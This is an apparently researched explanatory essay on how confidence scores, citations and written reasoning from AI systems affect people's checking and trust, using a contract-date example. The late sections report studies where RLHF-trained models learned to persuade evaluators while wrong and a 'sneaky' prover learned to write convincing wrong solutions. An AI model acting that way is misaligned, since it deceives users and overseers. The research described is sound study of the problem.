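Some displays of uncertainty lead people to check less. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. A baseline group saw only the answers. A second group also saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, and a third saw words shaded red according to the model's uncertainty about each one. A fourth saw the answer as a diagram of a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty score.

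The shaded words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about six points whether the AI was right or wrong, so the shading made people trust the AI more but didn't help them tell when it was right. One possible reason is that a few red words make the unshaded text look reliable, though a model can have high confidence in its wording and still get the facts wrong.

The argument diagram did not change agreement significantly, but people who saw it were less likely than the baseline group to open links (31.8% against 55.7%) or search the web (24.7% against 34.2%). One participant said there was no need to verify because the AI tool had summarised "all key information".

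This result can also be read more favourably. People with the diagram were about as accurate as the baseline group (64.6% against 65.7%), and their searches were better aimed. They searched the web on 34% of the questions where the AI was wrong and only 16% of those where it was right, whereas the baseline group showed no significant difference. A good signal should lead people to check fewer answers and to choose the ones that deserve doubt. The group was no faster than the others, though, so they seem to have spent the time they saved on reading the diagram.

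None of the displays improved accuracy. This doesn't show that accurate uncertainty scores would fail, because Villavicencio and colleagues used common methods for estimating uncertainty and did not select answers based on how good the estimates were. They note that current methods often still give wrong answers too much confidence. The three displays also differed in more than their level of detail. A diagram of arguments may discourage outside checking because it resembles an explanation, whatever its scores are.

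Because of the cost rule, however, even a perfectly calibrated signal can replace checking. Suppose the company had been checking all thousand dates, at a total cost of $14,000, and the analyst caught 80 of the 100 errors. It now buys the sorting system from the table, and she checks only the 200 dates marked 60%. The total cost falls to $6,000, but she catches 64 errors, so 16 more wrong dates reach the calendar. If a wrong date really costs $100, the company has good reason to accept that. The signal is accurate and she has used it correctly, but four-fifths of the dates now take effect without a person judging them.

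The signal is also worst at finding the errors among those 800 dates. Calibration is an average over many answers, so it can hide a group with a high error rate. Suppose that 40 of the 800 contracts have amendments, and that 15 of those 40 dates are wrong, compared with 5 of the other 760. The system is still right on 97.5% of the 800, so its confidence is calibrated, but the dates from amended contracts are wrong 37.5% of the time. An analyst who knows that amendments cause trouble would have opened those contracts. If she defers to the score, she doesn't use that knowledge, which the score doesn't reflect.

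If the analyst skips the confident answers, she also loses the evidence that would show whether the scores are still reliable. If the company starts using a new contract template and the error rate among the 800 rises from 2.5% to 10%, the expected loss there rises from $2,000 to $8,000. She could keep checking a random sample of them. Fifty checks at $12 each cost $600 and would find one error on average at the old rate and four at the new one. Small samples are noisy, so she might need several rounds to be sure the rate had changed, but without them she would learn about the change from missed deadlines.

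### Training models to report their uncertainty

Steyvers and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why models' answers may sound more certain than the models' internal confidence supports. The first is that developers train chatbots on human ratings, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations, which sound convincing whether or not the answer is right. The second is that a model generates text one piece at a time, so once it has produced an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it. Their experiments don't test either hypothesis, but if the first is correct, changing the training reward might change how certain the answers sound.

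Ordinary training for correct answers gives a model no reason to state its confidence honestly. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the reward is the same whatever confidence comes with it. A proper scoring rule, by contrast, gives the best expected score to the model that reports its true probability of being right. The Brier score is one. If an answer has a probability q of being right and the model reports p, the expected penalty is

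q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on p, so the expected penalty is smallest when p equals q. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.24 for reporting 60% and 0.33 for reporting 90%.

A developer can build this penalty into reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The model gives an answer and a confidence, a grader marks the answer right or wrong, and the reward depends on both. The penalty alone would be a bad reward, because the model could avoid it completely by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Adding a point for a right answer solves this. The reward is then y − (p − y)², and its expected value is

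q² − (p − q)².

An answer with a 60% chance of being right now earns 0.36 on average if the model reports 60% confidence and 0.27 if it reports 90%. A deliberately wrong answer earns nothing. The model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting the real chance that it is right. The rule also rewards discrimination, since the sorting system in the table has a lower average penalty than the flat one. A developer can also train the self-check separately, by giving the model feedback on how well it recognises its wrong answers as well as on the answers themselves.

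In the Steyvers experiments, even the older models' internal probabilities carried some information about which of their answers were wrong, and their default explanations conveyed little of it. This suggests that such training has something to work with. But the mathematics guarantees honest confidence only for a model that has fully learned to maximise the reward, and only on questions like those in training. Someone also has to know the right answers to the training questions, which is easy for trivia, but for termination dates somebody has to have read the contracts and the amendments. A buyer can't assume that scores calibrated on a developer's questions will stay calibrated on its own files, just as it can't assume that a reported error rate will hold there.

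People can misread even accurate confidence scores. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge earlier work in which making an AI look more confident than it was sometimes improved people's decisions, because people interpret probabilities poorly. They worry that inflating confidence would increase both kinds of mistake in demanding or high-stakes work. It would also leave the analyst without a number she could use in the cost rule. A more transparent option is to display the score with an explanation, such as "of the dates marked 60%, about 6 in 10 were right". Warren and colleagues also recommend explaining what a score represents and where it comes from. That might correct the belief that high confidence means the AI has already verified the answer, although their experiment did not test such an explanation. None of these experiments compared languages, so it is unclear whether a hedge that makes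 English speakers more careful has the same effect in translation.

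## Citations a reader can check

A confidence score can show the analyst which dates to check, and a citation can make each check quicker by pointing her to the clause that settles the date. Real citations often fall short of this, in different ways.

When people say that an answer "has citations", they may mean any of four things:

- The source exists. The contract really does have a clause 14.
- The source supports the claim. Clause 14 says what the answer claims it says.
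- The system derived the answer from the source, and did not write the answer first and attach a clause afterwards.
- The reader can find the passage quickly, because the citation points to a sentence and not to a 60-page file.

Researchers use "citation faithfulness" to mean that an AI drew its statement from the source it cites. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) defines a citation as faithful if the cited document actually had a causal influence on the statement, and notes that people usually assume this without checking.

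An unfaithful citation can still support its claim. Suppose most contracts in the folder run for three years, so the model guesses three years for this one and then cites clause 2, which happens to agree. An analyst who checks this answer is not misled about this contract, but she may conclude that the system reads clause 2, when it could guess three years again for a contract that runs for two. A citation that supports the claim is enough for checking a single answer. Faithfulness matters more to a company that wants to accept the remaining answers unchecked, because it affects how well the checked answers predict whether the others are right.

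### Precision and recall

Citation recall is the share of claims whose citations support them, counting only claims that need a source. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Suppose the analyst asks about one contract and gets four claims with three citations.

| Claim | Citation | What the passage says | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agreement began on 1 March 2024 | Page 1 | It began on 1 March 2024 | Yes |
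| It runs for three years | Clause 2 | The term is three years | Yes |
| Either party can end it on 60 days' notice | Clause 14 | Either party can end it on 90 days' notice | No |
| Nobody has amended it | None | | No |

The citations support two of the four claims, so recall is 50%. Two of the three citations support their claim, so precision is 67%. If the system dropped the citation to clause 14, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 50%. A system can therefore get high precision by citing only what is easy to cite. The uncited claim also takes the most work to check, since the analyst has to look for amendments herself. It may still be true, because neither measure depends on whether a claim is correct.

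Both scores depend on what counts as support. In the grading instructions that *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses for research agents, a sentence that states a concrete fact without a citation scores zero for recall. For precision, a passage passes if it supports some key points of the claim. Clause 14 would probably pass because it says that either party can end the agreement by giving notice. Precision would then be 100% even though the analyst would still have the wrong notice period.

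### How often sources support the claims

The largest recent audit covers AI Overviews, the summaries that Google displays above its search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and got 7,583 overviews. They split these into separate claims and used another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to compare 98,020 claims with the text of the cited pages. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. No cited page mentioned the claim for 7.0% of all claims, a cited page contradicted it for 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other for 1.4%. Human reviewers agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they checked.

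The true rate may be lower, because the researchers did not collect text from social media or video sites. If those pages supported every claim they could have, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather pages had also changed by the time the researchers read them. But the test was lenient in one respect, because a claim passed if any of the overview's sources supported it. The median overview had eight sources, so a reader might have to open several to find the right one.

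The AI company Oumi reported worse figures. The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) reports that Oumi analysed 4,326 Google searches based on SimpleQA, a factual test from OpenAI. Google's AI Overviews were right 85% of the time with the Gemini 2 model and 91% with Gemini 3. But The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the linked pages did not fully back 37% of the right answers with Gemini 2, and 56% with Gemini 3. The overviews therefore became more accurate but harder to verify. These figures imply that the share of answers that were both right and fully backed fell from about 54% to 40%.

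Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not reflect what people search for, and that Oumi used one AI model to grade another. Google has since released newer Gemini models. Oumi's 56% conflicts less with Xu and colleagues' 11% than it appears to, because the 11% is for individual claims. In their sample, 58% of whole overviews had at least one unsupported claim.

Deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, seem to have more trouble. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 130 research questions and tested whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. The table shows six of the 14 models.

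| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over 92% of the links still worked and led to relevant pages, so a reader who clicked through quickly would not notice the problem. The researchers suspect that a model with more passages to combine is more likely to attribute a fact to the wrong one.

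Onweller and colleagues' scoring may be too strict. When a citation came at the end of a passage, they applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including some that the model may not have meant it to cover. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes much higher figures from DeepResearch Bench, one of their two sources of questions. Citation accuracy there ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a 2026 test based on real user requests, the best system reached only 65% for citation quality. These figures come from different systems and scoring rules, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since. To interpret a claim of "94% citation accuracy" in a brochure, a buyer would need to know how the seller defined it.

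Medical answers can also cite real sources that don't support their claims. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven models on 800 questions, with 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50 to 90% of responses lacked full support from their sources. About 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search, which OpenAI has since replaced, were unsupported. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined 4,979 citations from OpenEvidence, a clinical tool that retrieves documents before it answers. They found no confirmed fabrications, but did not test whether the sources supported the answers. Health was the best-supported topic in Xu and colleagues' audit, at 94.8% of claims, but the audit included only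 74 health overviews.

Invented sources have received more attention than unsupported claims, partly because courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing invented cases. But invented sources now seem to be the smaller problem in systems that search before they answer. In a study of news citations that Columbia Journalism Review published in 2025, more than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 cited fabricated or broken links, according to Search Engine Land's *AI search engines often make up citations and answers*. In Onweller and colleagues' tests, at least 94% of links worked for every model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The two studies used different tasks, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of progress.

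Fabricated references still reach print. An audit in *The Lancet* found 4,046 fakes among 97.1 million references in biomedical papers, according to Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026). That is about one in 24,000, but the rate had grown more than twelvefold since 2023. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* explains that the fakes had correct formatting, real researchers' names and plausible dates. Looking up a fake reference would have exposed it, so presumably the authors, reviewers and editors didn't look them up.

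### How often people open the sources

In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 13 of 75 authors who used AI said they had cited papers it suggested without reading them.

Ordinary search users check even less. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed web browsing by 900 American adults during March 2025. People clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. The study tracked only the first three sources in each overview, and people may search differently when they want a quick answer. But Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%, so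 overviews seem to reduce how much people read.

A low click rate can be reasonable when a mistake does little harm, such as a wrong release date for a film. It is more worrying when people have a reason to check and still don't. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from the July 2025 versions of nine AI assistants. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. Their satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5, even with assistants whose references were poor.

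People open sources more often when they have to commit to an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult factual questions and gave them answers from a fictional AI, half of which included links. Participants opened at least one link for 26% of the answers that had them, but 189 people never opened any and 45 did so for every answer that had them. In an earlier study by the same team, 16 people thought aloud as they worked with ChatGPT. The rate was 64%, but they knew someone was watching.

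Participants in the larger experiment also opened sources about as often when the AI was right as when it was wrong. The links alone gave them no reason to doubt one answer more than another.

### Do citations improve people's judgement?

The same experiment measured how often people agreed with the AI, whose answers were right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both, or neither.

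| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources alone led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. An explanation alone led them to accept more of both. When people had both sources and an explanation, they accepted wrong answers about as often as when they had neither.

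Opening a source helped, but most people who did so still gave the wrong answer when the AI was wrong. They answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources and did not open them, and they spent about a minute longer on the question. The people who opened sources may also have been more careful to begin with. These were good conditions for citations, because Kim and colleagues had confirmed that every source was real and relevant.

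People could catch some errors with a little attention and no source, because the evidence was already on the screen. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had a self-contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one.

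Whether people answer more accurately with sources or with explanations depends on how often the AI is right. When it was right 50% of the time, people answered 52.6% of questions correctly with sources alone and 47.7% with an explanation alone. If they agreed at the same rates with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would get 69.2% right with sources and 72.1% with an explanation. These last figures are a rough guide, because people would probably behave differently with a better AI. But when most of the AI's answers are right, anything that makes people agree with it more will tend to raise their accuracy, even if it makes them worse at spotting errors.

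Citations can also raise trust without anyone reading them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers had zero, one or five citations, and for some participants these were random links taken from other people's questions. Citations raised trust, though random ones raised it less, and five raised it no more than one. Even the non-random citations were unfaithful in the sense above, because the researchers found them by searching Google for the chatbot's finished answer.

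People checked only 9.8% of the answers that had citations, where checking meant hovering over the citation number to see the web address. Hovering was enough to expose a random link. When people checked answers with random citations, their trust scores averaged about the same as for answers with no citations (7.55 and 7.73). People generally trusted the answers they checked less, though they may have checked them because they were already doubtful.

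In a larger experiment, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) showed 4,927 American adults real AI Overviews on topics such as gun control and vaccines. Links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and broken or invented links had the same effect as valid ones. Ding and colleagues' participants saw ten answers in a row with the same kind of citation, which may have given them more chances to notice bad ones. Li and Aral also found that people who trusted AI search more clicked more and spent less time evaluating the results, so a click does not always indicate doubt.

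### When a citation makes checking cheaper

The $5 check in the contract example assumed that the citation always led to the right clause. Suppose instead that the analyst opens the citation for $5 and, if it doesn't support the date, searches the contract the old way for another $12. If a share s of citations support their claims, a check costs on average

5 + 12(1 − s) dollars.

That is about $7.80 at Claude Opus 4.5's support rate of 77%, and about $11.30 at GPT-5.4's 48%. Below 42%, she would do better to ignore the citations and search the contract from the start. These support rates come from web research, and citations to a single contract are probably more reliable. A failed citation is also a useful warning that the date may be wrong. But the saving depends heavily on support, the property that is hardest for readers to see.

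Whether a reader checks a citation also depends on how quickly she can find the passage. *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) compared four ways of displaying sources to 372 people who wrote short essays with a chatbot's help. One was a sidebar that aligned an extract from each source with the sentence citing it. As the number of citations grew, people with the sidebar scored higher on an automated measure of critical thinking than people with the other displays. Everyone had to cite at least four sources, so the experiment doesn't show that a hurried reader would look at the extracts if given a sidebar.

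A reader who doesn't check a citation can use it only as a sign of quality. Like a confidence score, that sign is useful only if right answers have citations more often than wrong ones. Every overview in Xu and colleagues' sample had at least one citation, so the presence of a citation could not help a reader choose which overviews to doubt. A system that cited sources only when it had found support, and left its other claims without citations, would give readers a more useful signal, although its answers might look less impressive.

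### Accurate citations to unreliable sources

A citation can pass all four tests and still lead to a wrong answer. Suppose an unsigned draft of a contract gives its end date as 2026, but the signed version gives 2027. The system reads the draft, answers "2026" and quotes the sentence that gives that date. Precision and recall are both 100%. *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024), which presents a method for training models to cite more accurately, warns that a correctly cited passage can itself be false, and that the citation can then create a false sense of trust.

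Xu and colleagues scored the cited websites for credibility and found almost no correlation (0.045) with whether the sources supported the claims. A reader who recognises a respected newspaper in the list therefore learns little about whether it supports the sentence. On average, the sites cited in the overviews were more credible than the ordinary results on the same page, but about 14% of the citations led to social media and similar platforms.

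Other sources may not be independent of AI. In *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied searches on subjects that can affect people's health or finances. AI Overviews cited AI-generated pages more often than human-written ones, even when the researchers controlled for search ranking. If such a page repeats a mistake that the model would also make, a reader who checks the citation will see the mistake apparently confirmed and become more confident in it.

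Kim and colleagues' experiment could not detect this danger because its sources were generally accurate. In it, 45 people wrote that they had rejected the AI's answer when the links contradicted it. That was sensible with generally accurate sources, but with bad ones it would sometimes lead people to reject a right answer.

Even so, the citation lets the analyst see that the date comes from a file called "draft", and she knows that her company doesn't rely on drafts. A stranger to the company might not notice the problem. If 40 of the thousand dates cite files from the same folder of drafts, she can also find all 40 by sorting the list by source.

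## Reasoning a reader can follow and test

Some answers, such as the end date of a contract that renews automatically, have no passage to cite, so the analyst has to follow the system's reasoning instead. Many of an agent's decisions also have no passage to cite. When it chooses between two versions of a file, for example, it can only give her a reason for its choice.

### One report, three grades

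Lumbroso discusses a reason of this kind from programming. Two people have edited the same code in incompatible ways, and an agent has to decide which edit to keep. It reports, "I kept the newer version because the older one used a removed endpoint." An endpoint is an address where a program accepts requests, so code that calls a removed one will fail.

The report is legible as it stands. Adding "if the endpoint is still in service, keep the older version" would make it contestable, because a colleague who knows the endpoint came back last week could then object. Verifying it requires testing what the agent does, not just looking up whether the endpoint is gone. The reason could be true and still have played no part in the decision, since the agent might keep the newer version every time.

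The grade also depends on the reader. Lumbroso describes having AI systems build a mobile app in a programming language he never needed to read. He could try the app to verify claims about what it let people do, but the reasons for the technical choices were legible and contestable to him without being verifiable.

Reasons that are open to dispute can still help people catch mistakes. Lumbroso maintains a public tool that frees disk space, and a draft decision recommended switching off one of its options by default. A collaborator checked the draft against the code and found that the option had been off since 2022, so Lumbroso withdrew the recommendation. He presents such cases as illustrations rather than controlled evidence. Most come from his own work, with no comparison group, and a skilled programmer with a capable model might have done just as well without recording any reasons.

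### Testing a reason by changing the task

Lumbroso proposes a "reconstruction test" to check whether a stated reason affected an agent's choice. A reader, either a person or a model, who took no part in the work sees only the written record. The tester describes a change to the task, such as "the endpoint is back in service", and the reader predicts whether the agent would now choose differently. The tester then runs the same version of the same model twice without the record, once with the original instructions and once with the change included. The prediction is right if it matches the difference between the two runs.

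The tester also needs a change that should make no difference, such as a new colour scheme.

| Change to the task | Reader predicts | Agent keeps | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint restored | Older version | Older version | The choice depends on the stated reason |
| Endpoint restored | Older version | Newer version | The reason was decoration, or the agent had good grounds to ignore it |
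| New colour scheme | Newer version | Newer version | The choice is stable |
| New colour scheme | Newer version | Older version | The agent had a reason it did not state, or its choices vary at random |

A failed prediction is therefore cause for investigation, but it doesn't prove that the agent made up its reason. A successful prediction doesn't show that the reason is true, either, because an agent that relies on an outdated list of endpoints could pass the test while making the wrong choice.

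This is too much work for every decision, so Lumbroso intends it for occasional audits of a sample. He has not yet run it on any case. His records also show that people and agents can fail earlier, when they write down what would overturn a decision. In a review he reports, all ten entries instead stated what would be lost by reversing it. An entry like "We would lose a week" does not tell a reader when to reverse the decision, so she has nothing to test.

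### Readable reasoning and faithful reasoning

Reasoning is faithful if the stated steps produced the answer. Lumbroso cites 2023 research by Turpin and colleagues showing that a model's stated reasoning can leave out the features that drove its answer. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, which makes their answers more accurate, but the text is not necessarily a record of how the model worked.

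Reasoning that is useful to a model can also be hard for people to read. For *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and they later became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports user studies in which people found summaries of the DeepSeek R1 model's reasoning, and explanations written afterwards, easier to understand than the original text. But a summary is one step further from whatever the model used to reach its answer. Some experimental models do their intermediate work entirely in numbers, which leaves no text to read.

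Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which steps in a model's written reasoning influenced later ones. They took the reasoning that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had written for simple maths problems. For each target sentence, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the target sentence again. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it.

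They then gave 50 questions to 80 people with university degrees. Each question listed four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target. Participants chose the right one 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody got more than 48%. When at least half of them agreed on an answer, it was right only about 40% of the time.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although the earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres is the obvious choice. When the researchers deleted the "Hmm" sentence, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find".

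This is a severe test, because a deletion can change the next sentence without changing the final answer, and the model may well have reached the same total by another route. The experiment therefore shows that people are bad at predicting how one sentence influences another, not that they can't find the steps the answer depends on. Participants also did better with DeepSeek-R1 (38%) than with Qwen-3 (21%), so some models' reasoning may be easier to interpret. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a model's reasoning as a plain account of how it reached its answer.

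As with citations, someone who only wants to check one answer may not need a faithful account of how the AI reached it. The analyst can look up the signing date, the term and any renewal herself, however the AI produced its reasoning. Faithfulness matters more if she can't check the whole argument.

### What explanations do to people's judgement

Early studies of explanations, from before chatbots became common, had discouraging results. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), people judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. An AI recommended an answer and showed its confidence. Some participants also saw an explanation, either highlighted text in the reviews or a short argument for the LSAT questions. Each group had about 100 people, and the AI was roughly as accurate as people working alone.

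Adding an explanation to the confidence score did not significantly improve people's accuracy. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the score alone and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the AI's choice. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations led people to accept more of the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, so accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because people could easily recognise most of its mistakes.

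The researchers also tried having the AI argue for each of its two best answers when it was unsure. People then agreed less often with the doubtful recommendations, but they were no more accurate overall. An argument for the alternative may make people more suspicious without helping them work out which answer is right.

A different type of explanation did better in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, a 2023 study by Chen, Liao and colleagues. They asked 26 people to think aloud while predicting incomes and classifying biographies with an AI's help. Showing people how much each piece of information had contributed to the AI's prediction increased overreliance. Showing them two similar past cases, with the AI's prediction and the correct answer for each, reduced it, and the people and the AI together outperformed either alone.

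The examples gave participants evidence about the AI's record, which they could compare with their own knowledge. Similarly, the analyst could be shown two earlier contracts with the same type of renewal clause, along with the dates the system gave and the dates a lawyer confirmed. If the system got both wrong, she should open the current contract and check the date herself. The study was small, though, and about three-quarters of the participants either often used machine-learning tools or considered themselves experts, so they may have been unusually good at spotting unreliability.

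Explanations from language models have similar effects to the older kind. In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment on citations, an explanation without sources made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied whether people notice flaws in the reasoning itself. They showed each of 800 people one case consisting of a picture, a short scenario, a model's moral verdict and its step-by-step reasoning. They had planted a single type of error in some of the reasoning.

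| Planted error | People who said the reasoning contained an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| A missing premise or step | 39.4% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |

People found omissions hardest to detect. Omissions were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined reasoning from six models without planting errors in it. Confident wording, such as "definitely" or "it is evident that", made people less likely to report an error but left their trust and agreement about the same. People trusted the system more when they agreed with its verdict (a correlation of 0.82). Moral questions are a hard test because readers have no agreed answer to compare with the verdict. On the other hand, the researchers asked everyone directly whether the reasoning contained an error, which people who read such text at work are rarely asked.

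An overlooked contract amendment is an omission too. Under the cost table's assumptions, the analyst catches 95% of errors by reading legible reasoning, at $9 a check, so reading it is worthwhile for any date with more than about a 9.5% chance of being wrong. If she caught only 39% of errors, that threshold would rise to 23%.

The layout of the reasoning may also matter. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested six formats on 50 people they recruited in university classes. GPT-5 solved maths, logic and factual problems in each format, and the researchers planted one error in some of the solutions. With plain step-by-step text, participants found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and reported errors in 7.7% of correct solutions. When the solution stated a plan and then carried it out, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%.

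Participants nonetheless preferred the plan format by 13 votes to 11, too narrow a margin to show that people prefer the wrong format. The accuracy figures are also uncertain, because each format got at most 50 judgements, split between flawed and correct solutions. The clearest lesson is that the number of headings and stages in an explanation is a poor guide to how easy it is to check, since adding structure made some errors harder to find.

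These participants did far better than those in Levy and colleagues' experiment, but their task was easier. They had to find a wrong sum or a false premise, which they could do by comparing the argument with the problem, without working out what had influenced the model.

### When training rewards approval

To train chatbots on human ratings, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model learns to predict the ratings and supplies the reward. If raters can't always tell whether an answer is right, RLHF also rewards answers that only look right.

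*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that models trained with RLHF on question answering and programming learned to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong. To test whether flawed ratings were the cause, the researchers also trained models with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. This training had fewer side effects and made the models more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. In question answering, the reward did not improve the explanations, so evaluators often found them unconvincing and answered "unsure".

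Rewarding approval therefore produced convincing mistakes, while rewarding only correctness produced right answers that people had trouble recognising. Later researchers have looked for better feedback. *RLHS* (2025), for example, proposes simulating what happens after an answer is used, so that people can rate it with hindsight. An analyst who rates an end date on the day she receives it may approve of a confident mistake, but she probably wouldn't after seeing that it led to a missed renewal.

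### Prover-verifier games

Kirchner and colleagues tried to train a model to be both correct and easy to check. Their method is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover writes solutions to maths problems, and the verifier scores how likely each is to be correct. The researchers tell the prover to convince the verifier, using correct solutions in the "helpful" role and wrong ones in the "sneaky" role.

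The aim is a verifier that is complete, meaning it accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions, and sound, meaning it rejects every wrong solution, however cleverly a sneaky prover writes it. Training alternates between the verifier and the prover. The verifier first learns from solutions that the researchers know to be right or wrong, and the prover then learns to score well with that verifier. In the next round, a new verifier also learns from the latest sneaky solutions.

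The prover's reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for its batch. A solution fits the prover's role if it is correct in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky one.

- If V′ is above zero and the solution fits the role, the reward is V′.
- If V′ is above zero and the solution does not fit the role, the reward is −V′.
- If V′ is zero or below, the reward is −1.

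A helpful solution that scores 0.8 above average earns 0.8 if it is right and loses 0.8 if it is wrong. A correct solution that is less convincing than average loses a full point, so in this case the prover does slightly better with a convincing mistake than with an unconvincing right answer. The researchers still found that training went better with this reward than with one that put correctness first.

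Kirchner and colleagues gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. As training went on, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those of the starting model, and many more of them were correct. People became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. If it holds, the method also produces a model that is good at writing mistakes people miss. Such a model could help train checkers, but it would be dangerous in the wrong product.

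The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable with a much smaller verifier. A verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard to read, perhaps because a strong verifier can follow arguments that people can't.

The legible model was less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report that it was 60% accurate, compared with 80% for a model trained only for correctness, so it made twice as many errors. A person who catches half of the accurate model's errors would have to catch three-quarters of the legible model's errors to let through equally few. The legible model is therefore worse for work that nobody checks.

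Kim and Lee try to avoid this trade-off by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites the solution in a form that a small verifier can check, keeping the same final answer. On a set of school maths problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A model trained with their version of the ordinary game was right only 22.3% of the time.

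These results come from small, old models, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They acknowledge that the ordinary game may have done badly because its prover could not reason before writing its proof. A harder problem with their method is that when the solver is wrong, the translator still has to write an argument designed to convince, and the verifier or the human reader has to find the flaw in it.

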